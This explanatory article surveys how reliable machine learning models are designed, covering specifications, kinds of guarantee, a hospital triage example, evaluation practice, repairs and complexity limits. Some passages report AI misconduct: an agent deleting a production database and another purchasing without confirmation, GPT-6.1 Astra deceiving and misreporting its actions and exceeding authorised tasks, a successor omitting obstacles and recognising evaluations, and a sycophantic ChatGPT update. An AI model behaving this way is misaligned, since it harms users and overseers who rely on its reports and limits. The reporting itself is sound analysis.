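# Designing reliable machine learning models from scratch: current practice, design principles and tractable models

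## What does it mean for a machine learning model to be reliable?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. A programmer writes the general form of the model, and an automatic procedure fits it to many examples. The fitted model takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood test results, and returns an output, such as a label or the probability of a disease. Spam filters, machine translation systems and chatbots are examples. Developers usually train a model, test it, and repair it when it fails. Designing a reliable model from scratch would mean choosing its structure and training so that it meets stated requirements from the start. Whether anyone can do that depends a good deal on what "reliable" means, and the word has several meanings.

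### Models, data and probability

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, also known as weights in neural networks. Large networks have billions of them. Training starts with more or less arbitrary parameter values. At each step, it runs the model on examples with known answers, computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many steps, the developers freeze the parameters and run the model on a test set of examples kept out of training. The test score, an average over those examples, is good evidence of how the model will perform on further cases from the same source, but weak evidence of how it will perform on any others.

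Many models output probabilities, and it matters which ones. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of quantities can take. For a disease D, a test result T and a fever reading F, each simply yes or no, there are eight combinations, and P(D, T, F) gives a number to each, with the eight adding up to one. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of some quantities once someone has observed others:

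P(D | T) = P(D, T) / P(T)

Both terms on the right come from the joint distribution by marginalisation, which means summing over the variables whose values are unknown. P(D, T) is the joint probability with fever plus the joint probability without it.

A query is a question about a probability distribution, such as the chance of a disease given a test result when other readings are missing. Peharz (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that an ordinary neural classifier learns to answer only one query, the probability of the label given all the inputs. It can't sensibly predict some inputs from the others because it contains no distribution over the inputs. A model of the whole joint distribution can in principle answer any query, but with a hundred yes-or-no variables, this can require summing more terms than any computer could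 add. Probabilistic circuits are one response to that difficulty. They are networks of sums and products with structural rules that allow chosen queries to be computed efficiently.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses pictures of dogs to distinguish two common forms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the answer stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs is given a drawing of one. Under subpopulation shift, the new cases come from only part of the original range, such as terriers. The frequency of the answers can also change, as when an infection becomes more common in winter. Testing on data from the original source does not reveal any of these shifts.

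### Performing as required

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's ability to do what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. A specification sets out these requirements as a precise statement of what a model must or must not do. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from engineering: the system must never enter an unsafe state, or it must reach a desired state within a given time. A model is reliable if it meets its specification on the inputs and under the conditions that it will face in use. A model with a high average score on a test set can still fall far short of this standard. For example, the average can hide a small group of patients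 for whom a medical model is nearly always wrong.

Specifications vary by task, but some requirements are common. A model should be accurate, and if it is used outside the laboratory, it should remain accurate under distribution shift. It should also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies. For example, among the patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of disease, about 20 per cent should have it. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that gives every patient the hospital's average rate is calibrated but does not help a doctor distinguish between patients. A model should also be robust to small changes, so that a little noise in an image or a harmless rewording of an instruction leaves the output roughly the same. There may be hard rules too, such as never recommending a dose above the legal maximum. When an input is missing, the output should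 be based on what the remaining inputs support, not on an invented value. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, also calls for a mechanism to catch inputs outside the model's domain.

Fairness is the hardest of these properties to specify. NIST notes that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and that people with disabilities may still be unable to use a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups. A specification can include a fairness requirement, such as equal rates of missed disease in men and women, but someone has to choose that requirement, and other choices are usually defensible.

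In practice, a model can improve on one of these properties without improving much on the others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It scored 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For example, an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, but users can plan around only the first. Improving one property doesn't always come at the expense of others, though. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared over 500 models and found that designing for one metric did not necessarily hold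 back the others, and that some techniques improved several together. NIST does warn that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Because improving one property may not improve another, a specification has to name each one that matters.

### Designing in and repairing afterwards

Post hoc repair means fixing a trained model after finding a fault. For example, recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, and an output filter blocks forbidden answers. Such fixes often take little work and often succeed, but they address only the faults that someone has found. Design from scratch starts with the requirement. For example, if a higher reading on a blood test must never lower the estimated risk, the developer can choose a form of model that meets this requirement whatever parameter values training produces.

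Chiatti and colleagues describe a spectrum of assurances between those two approaches. It runs from networks that developers trained with no requirement in mind, which therefore need outside validation, to networks that are "verified by design" because the requirement is built into their architecture. In between are training methods that turn a rule into a penalty, which encourages compliance without ensuring it, and constraint layers, final stages that give zero probability to any output that breaks the rule. Developers can also train a network first and then look for a proof that it meets the requirement. Such a proof is as good as any other, but the search may instead turn up a counterexample, and the developer then has to repair or retrain the network.

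*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several research programmes that aim for systems guaranteed to meet a specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. It adds that the guarantee may cover only some modules of a system. This more modest aim is probably the realistic one for large systems.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee always rests on some description of the situation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), for example, safety guarantees combine a specification, a mathematical model of how the world behaves, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to that model. If the description is wrong, the guarantee may be useless even if it was derived correctly. Guarantees for machine learning models differ in what they take as given, which may be the model's weights, how the data arose, or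 the distribution the model has learned.

A deductive guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, given the model's weights. The standard example is robustness, where a classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of some input x*. Testing can't check all of those inputs, but a proof covers them all. The deployed system can still fail if its program differs from the mathematical model in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this gap is real. Verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. How much this matters depends on the margin the proof left.

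People state requirements about patients or aircraft, but a neural network handles only lists of numbers, so somebody has to translate each requirement into a statement about numbers before it can be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the numbers doesn't show that the network meets the original requirement.

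A statistical guarantee is a bound on error that holds with a stated probability, provided the data were sampled in the way the guarantee assumes. The best-known method, conformal prediction, gives a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees a level of coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. A system can meet this guarantee and still fail, because coverage is an average over many cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage met its target over a whole test set but not for particular classes of image, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against the common mistake of applying a 90 per cent guarantee to an individual prediction.

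The sampling assumption can also be false. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, the target coverage was 0.90, but coverage fell from 0.97 on validation data to 0.22 on records from a different hospital dataset. Two of the models still gave a single, definite answer for nearly every patient, and that answer was wrong for roughly three in four. A COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), reported coverages between 83.6 and 99.9 per cent in validation and between 12 and 100 per cent at test time. These results do not contradict the theorem behind the method, because its guarantee does not extend to data from another source.

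A model-relative guarantee is an exact answer about the distribution that the model has learned. In Peharz's example, a doctor wants to infer a quantity such as cerebral blood flow from 20 measurements in a patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but two sensors have dropped out. Marginalisation removes the two missing readings, and conditioning on the other 18 gives a distribution for blood flow. Peharz treats this as the final answer only if the joint distribution is the true one or close to it, the 18 readings are all the information there is, and the calculation is exact. A suitable model can guarantee that the calculation is exact, but the system can still fail if the learned distribution is wrong about the patients.

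### A hospital triage model

For example, a model might help an emergency department decide which patients to see first. D is whether the patient has a certain disease, T is whether a quick test is positive or negative, and F is the patient's temperature in degrees, which the simplest version reduces to "fever" or "no fever". The model gives a probability for D and recommends seeing the patient now, having them wait, or sending them home. A real triage model would have many more inputs, but these three variables are enough to show the problem.

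F is often missing, as it is in real clinical records. In the data behind *Machine learning models powered by emergency medical services data enhance stroke triage*, ambulance crews recorded a temperature in under 7 per cent of cases and emergency departments in over 93 per cent. Hospital wards also miss some temperatures. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* examined about five million sets of vital signs, and 9.4 per cent lacked a temperature. A model trained on emergency-department records and then used in ambulances would therefore lack one of its three quantities for most patients.

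The hospital sets four requirements.

1. The model must never recommend sending home a patient with a positive test and a fever. This concerns every possible patient, including combinations of readings that no record contains, so it calls for a deductive guarantee.

2. A change of 0.1 °C in F must not move the probability of D by more than one percentage point, whatever T is. Thermometers are not accurate enough to justify a bigger jump. The guarantee is again deductive, and it has nothing to say about whether the probabilities are any good: a model that gives everybody a 5 per cent chance passes easily.

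3. The model must also report a set of answers for D ("yes", "no", or both when the case is unclear), and the set must contain the truth for at least 90 per cent of patients. Truth about patients cannot come out of the weights alone. The hospital needs a sample of patients with known diagnoses, and a statistical guarantee on top of it. It should ask for small sets as well, because a model that always answers "both" is never wrong. If it cares about fairness, it will want the 90 per cent separately for, say, older and younger patients, which is a stronger demand.

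4. When F is missing, the model must give P(D | T), the probability that follows from the test result after summing over the temperatures that the patient might have had. This calls for a model-relative guarantee, since the sum is over the model's own joint distribution.

The fourth requirement assumes that a missing temperature is missing at random, meaning that, given the readings that are present, its absence has no further connection with D. Peharz attaches this condition to his EEG example, where a sensor falls off for reasons unrelated to what the model predicts. In a hospital, the condition can fail. According to *The prediction of 24-h mortality by the respiratory rate and oxygenation index*, a study of Dutch emergency departments, temperature is among the vital signs that staff most often leave out, and staff often record no vital signs for a patient with a sprained ankle or a single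 fracture, because such patients are at low risk. A blank in the F column therefore suggests that staff thought the patient was not very ill, and P(D | T) leaves out this information. When a reading is not missing at random, the model needs another variable that records whether anyone took the temperature, and the query should condition on that variable as well.

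## How are reliable models built today, and where does the practice fail?

Most developers start with a model that has worked on a similar problem and improve it by repeatedly changing and testing it. When the score is good enough, they deploy the model, then fix the faults that testers or users find. This method produced today's most capable AI systems, but its weakness is that nearly every decision depends on an average score.

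### From training a model to renting one

Suppose the hospital's developers build the triage model this way. They collect the records of past patients with known diagnoses and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They train several versions of a network on the training set, varying the number of layers or the size of the training step, then keep the version that scores best on the validation set and run it on the test set. No step in this procedure uses the hospital's four requirements. A developer who wants a change of a tenth of a degree to make little difference can test for that and try again if the model fails, but the training only reduces the average loss.

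Many developers now start from a pretrained model instead of training a network from scratch. The model is usually a large language model, a network that a company has trained on an enormous body of text and then trained further to follow instructions. Developers send it a prompt, a text that sets out the task, and build their product around the replies. Some also fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on their own examples. The company has already chosen the architecture (the general form of the network), the data and the loss, and it often keeps the weights to itself. A hospital that wants the estimated risk never to fall as a blood reading rises can't build that rule into such a network. It can only write the rule into the prompt or check the answers afterwards. Without the weights, it also can't prove anything about the network for every input, because a deductive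 guarantee starts from them.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that most teams building agents now work this way. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, six of them in pilot projects, and surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used a closed model, whose weights the provider does not publish. Fourteen of the 20 used a model without training it further. Two teams said existing models already did what they needed. Others said fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the provider releases a new version.

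These teams get much of their reliability from the system around the model. Sixteen of the 20 fix the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, with freedom only within each step. Another investigates software failures in read-only mode, so it can write a report for an engineer but can't alter the running system. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Such limits do make a system more reliable, since an agent without write access can't delete a database whatever its weights are, but they mainly reduce the harm a wrong answer can do and do much less to make wrong answers rarer.

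Teams rely mostly on people to find their agents' wrong answers. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74 per cent had people check the outputs, 52 per cent used a language model as a judge, and 42 per cent used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. One reason is that teams often can't tell until later whether an output was correct. The team behind an insurance agent may learn of an error only when someone loses money or a patient waits longer for approval. Coding agents are easier to check, because developers can compile the program and run its tests. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages reflect leading teams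 better than the industry as a whole.

Young companies report similar trouble. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies from one startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Seventeen had low confidence in their own evaluation, seven had no explicit criteria for it, and only five had dedicated testing staff. Money alone would probably not solve the problem. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) studied 20 people who build agents for software engineering, 15 of them from large technology companies. Between February and May 2026, they described evaluation signals they could not trust, behaviour that became unstable when a provider updated its model, and trade-offs over safety. They also described "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team depends on code that none of its members fully understands. Survey respondents supported the proposed remedies for comprehension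 debt less strongly than most of the other remedies.

Poor evaluation has had practical consequences. Rabanser and colleagues describe three systems that failed in use after internal assessments had rated them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice.

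### Good test scores and bad models

A test on held-out data is informative only if the examples are new to the model. Leakage occurs when information that the model won't have in use gets into its training or test data. If a patient visited the hospital twice, and one visit is in the training set and the other in the test set, the triage model can score well by recognising the patient. If the records list a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing D, the model can infer the diagnosis from the prescription. Its test score will be excellent, but it will do worse on patients whom no doctor has seen yet, because their records won't list the drug.

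*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields and counts 294 affected papers. The count includes only papers that somebody had already checked, so it is a poor guide to how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked published studies on predicting civil wars, in which complex machine learning models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage. The response since then has mostly concerned reporting. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. A checklist helps careful researchers find leaks, but it can't show that none remain.

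Even a test without leaks can fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. Let F be the set of models that an architecture can represent, and let F* be the subset whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. Training returns some member of F*, and the test confirms that the model belongs there. If the members of F* behave differently on other data, neither training nor testing selects the one that the developer wants.

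The paper's simplest example of how this can happen is an epidemic. In a basic model, each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average (this D is not the disease in the triage example). Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20. Early case counts therefore fit both versions equally well, and fitting them more carefully would not show which is right. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 15 per cent of the population is infected in the first version and about 53 per cent in the second.

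D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance choices in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the usual test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated images. The researchers also found underspecification in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. These experiments date from 2020 and used much smaller models than today's, so the numbers are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the model.

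In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score as well as the faulty one, but the training procedure has no basis for choosing it. In a more familiar kind of failure, the wrong model scores best on the training data. The paper cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks help to predict cancer in the training data, so the best-scoring model must use them, and retraining would produce the same fault.

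Developers can look for such differences with stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. For the triage model, they could compare accuracy for older and younger patients, try records from another hospital, or raise one patient's temperature by 0.1 °C and see how much the probability changes. Stress tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. However, one of the paper's findings is encouraging for design from scratch, because it suggests that developers can constrain a model to behave in the right way without lowering its ordinary test score.

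People who use a provider's model face a related problem whenever the provider updates it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps an old model running alongside the new one because its prompts and tests depend on the old model's behavior, and upgrading could break the agent's workflow. The new version may well be better on average but still do worse in that workflow.

### Two repairs and their records

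Temperature scaling is one of the most successful repairs in machine learning. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

An ordinary network has a temperature, T, of 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that many networks of the time were overconfident and that adjusting T could largely correct this. The developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the T with the lowest loss on the validation set. If the triage model's score for "yes" is 3 higher than its score for "no", it gives the disease a probability of 95 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 1.5. Adjusting T never changes which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

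To measure the improvement, they grouped predictions with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling reduced this gap from about 16.5 percentage points to 1.3 for a 110-layer network that classified small images into 100 categories.

Later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, so large networks are not inevitably overconfident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that models well calibrated on ordinary test data often did not stay so under distribution shift, even after temperature scaling. A temperature that suits one hospital's patients may not suit another's, and temperature scaling includes no way to detect the mismatch.

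Defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, have a much worse record. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated 13 defences from leading conferences, using tests adapted to each one. All 13 were much weaker than their inventors had reported. Most of the inventors had tried to adapt their tests too, but had not gone far enough. The problem persists with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 more recent defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attacks. A defence that passes its inventors' tests may therefore still fail against a more thorough attack.

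### Why repairs do not add up

Repairs to the same model can interfere with one another. The hospital's second requirement was that a change of 0.1 °C must not move the probability of D by more than one percentage point. Suppose that each 0.1 °C raises the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores by 0.03. A small change in that difference moves the probability p of D by about p(1 − p) times as much, and p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The probability therefore moves by at most 0.75 percentage points, and the model passes. Then the developers find that the model is underconfident and repair it by dividing its scores by a softmax temperature of 0.5. This doubles the difference between the scores, so the same 0.1 °C can now move the probability by up to 1.5 points. The repair improves the calibration but breaks the second requirement, and a calibration test won't detect this.

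An output filter can also fail when data is missing. The developers could enforce the first requirement by blocking "send home" whenever the record shows a positive test and a fever. This always works if the record is complete and correct. But if nobody took the patient's temperature, the record shows no fever, so the filter does nothing and a patient with a positive test and a fever may go home. The developers could have written down this limit, but in practice a repair often comes with a list of the faults it fixed and no statement of when it stops working. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would have to include that statement.

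The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that training a model to improve some of its behaviour can make another property much worse. After its initial training on text, GPT-4 was very well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI then trained it further to make it more helpful and safer, and the gap grew to 7.4 points. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures do not carry over to its successors.

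In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's main model that combined several changes. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas, and the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have caused the problem. Its standard evaluations and A/B tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery.

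Corso and colleagues' comparison showed that repairs don't always conflict, but a developer usually has to measure again to find out whether two are compatible. Ten optional repairs allow 1,024 combinations, and few teams could test more than a handful thoroughly.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

Companies that train the largest models can make design choices that their customers can't, but they also find serious faults after training. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its most capable broadly deployed model. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model,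 and that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model did improve on what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished tasks may also reward getting around obstacles, including missing permissions. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI still had to investigate the cause when it announced the decision.

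OpenAI planned a very large post hoc repair. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company would keep the same base model, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour. Testing did find the faults before any public release, but only after OpenAI had trained the model, and nothing in the training had ruled them out.

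Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after abandoning the earlier update. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. On most tests of whether it behaved as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It adjusted the refusals in response, but thezvi considers the problem only partly mitigated.

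The system card also reports more signs that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated. This weakens the method of testing and repairing, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is poorer evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI has also relied on restrictions outside the model. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Smaller teams make a similar choice when they give their agents read-only access.

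### Alchemy or engineering?

Researchers were arguing about this way of working well before large language models. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award that he and Ben Recht had won for an influential older paper. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his complaint that the field was accumulating tricks that worked well but people understood very poorly. Rahimi gave the example of an engineer whose training run had collapsed because another team had changed how a software library rounded numbers. He accepted that alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect healthcare or public debate.

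Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable, but argued that engineers had almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He compared researchers who used only methods they could already explain to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought this attitude had already led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years.

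The record on capability supports LeCun's side of the argument. Companies built today's language models by enlarging and adjusting methods whose success nobody could fully explain, and they probably would not have built them if they had waited for a complete theory. The resulting systems are also useful. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 83 per cent of those who had compared alternatives preferred their agent to conventional software or human work. That figure is probably too favourable, because the respondents had chosen to deploy agents, but it is hard to dismiss.

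His historical examples are less reassuring about reliability. Early steam engines worked, but their boilers also exploded, and engineers needed better materials, inspections and a better understanding of pressure to make them safe. Windows on Theory also compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave it firmer foundations. A cipher can look secure for years because nobody capable has tried to break it. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated had looked secure for much the same reason.

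The field responded to some of Rahimi's criticism. In 2018, he and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic "sanity tests" on its results, as *Google AI Expert* reported. Removing parts this way is called ablation and is now routine in machine learning papers. Researchers also re-examined batch normalisation, a widely used way to speed up training that Rahimi had singled out. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) deliberately made those distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained well. The usual explanation was wrong, as Rahimi had suspected, even though the method was useful, as LeCun might have expected.

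None of this has given developers a dependable way to combine strong performance with guarantees. SPADS's *Verifiable deep learning for trustworthy AI*, the description of a doctoral project supervised from Edinburgh, says that AI methods typically have one or the other. Researchers proposing a project have a reason to emphasise the gap they hope to fill, but the experience of agent builders and of OpenAI is consistent with this claim. The project aims to develop the learning algorithm and its guarantee together, including for cases where the data in use differ from the training data.

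## Why is there no general recipe for a reliable model?

A general recipe would take any set of examples and any list of requirements, and return a model that meets them. Nobody has found one, partly for lack of effort, but there are other obstacles. Some mathematical results rule out parts of such a recipe, and others show that it would take too long to run on the hardest cases. People also often can't say precisely what they want a model to do. But each obstacle depends on particular conditions, and a developer who knows them can sometimes avoid it.

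### Learning needs assumptions

A model has to give answers for cases that are missing from its training data. Suppose the triage model has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the quick test is positive, whether the patient has a fever, and whether the patient is over 65. That makes eight kinds of patient. Suppose also that patients of the same kind either all have the disease or all don't. The hospital's records cover five of the eight kinds. The four kinds with a negative test were healthy, and patients aged 65 or under with a positive test and no fever had the disease. The model has to predict whether patients of the other three kinds, all with a positive test, have the disease.

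There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the three unknown answers. A model that predicts disease for all three makes no errors in one of these completions, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Its average is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 8 = 1.5

A model that predicts "healthy" for all three has the same average. So does every other model, because any prediction is wrong in half of the completions. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Every learning method gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right on average over all yes-or-no problems, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. This is one of several "no free lunch" theorems. Another shows that every learner does badly on some task on which another learner makes no mistakes.

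Wolpert's average gives every completion equal weight, so the five known answers give no information about the other three. Doctors usually know more about a disease than those five answers. Suppose they know that a fever or greater age never makes this disease less likely. Younger patients with a positive test and no fever have it, so the three unknown kinds of patient must have it too. The assumption leaves only one of the eight completions without any new records, and the model that predicts disease for all three kinds makes no errors. For a disease that mainly affects the young, the same assumption could produce three errors.

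Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data have far more structure than the data Wolpert averages over. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. For a string of bits picked at random, the chance that some program is at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), so at most about 0.2 per cent of strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. Almost all the data in Wolpert's average therefore have no pattern to learn.

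Labels in real datasets have patterns, and we can show this by using a classifier to compress them. Recording a label takes about −log₂ p bits if the classifier gave it probability p. A thousand yes-or-no diagnoses take 1,000 bits without a model. If a model gives each correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, they take about 152 bits, plus the bits needed to store the model. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the data tables they tried, to well below their uncompressed size. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them, and the networks still generalised. They conclude that a flexible model biased towards simple solutions can handle many kinds of problem, so developers need not tailor a learner to each one.

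This is a good answer to the claim that Wolpert's theorem makes general-purpose learning impossible. It helps much less with reliability, because a preference for simple patterns mainly improves average accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. The paper treats adversarial inputs and inputs from a different distribution as separate questions. Simple patterns can also mislead a model, as the surgeons' ink marks misled the skin-lesion classifier. A hospital using such a classifier still has to supply assumptions about its own patients.

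### Checking and reasoning can take too long

Even with the right assumptions, the developer still has to compute a sum over missing readings for the hospital's fourth requirement and prove that the first two hold for every input. Both tasks are easy with three variables, but their difficulty in larger models depends on how fast the work grows with the number of variables, n. A problem with 100 variables takes 10,000 steps if the work grows as n², but about 10³⁰ steps if it grows as 2ⁿ.

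Computer scientists group problems into classes by difficulty. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a choice that works. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true.

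Marginalisation can require this kind of counting. A graphical model describes a joint distribution as a network of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few others. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 when "(X₁ or X₂) and (not X₁ or X₃)" is true. Four of the eight outcomes make it true, so P(Y = 1) = 4/8. For any formula over n coins, P(Y = 1) is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so a method that always computed this probability quickly could also count the solutions quickly. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that inference in graphical models is NP-hard, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is #P-hard and that even approximate answers can be hard to compute. Peharz describes inference as NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, and as generally hard in neural networks that represent whole joint distributions.

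A similar problem arises in proving properties of neural networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). A unit is on when its input z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than a trillion for 40 units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A network can therefore represent a logical formula, and finding out whether its output can ever reach 1 means finding out whether the formula has a solution.

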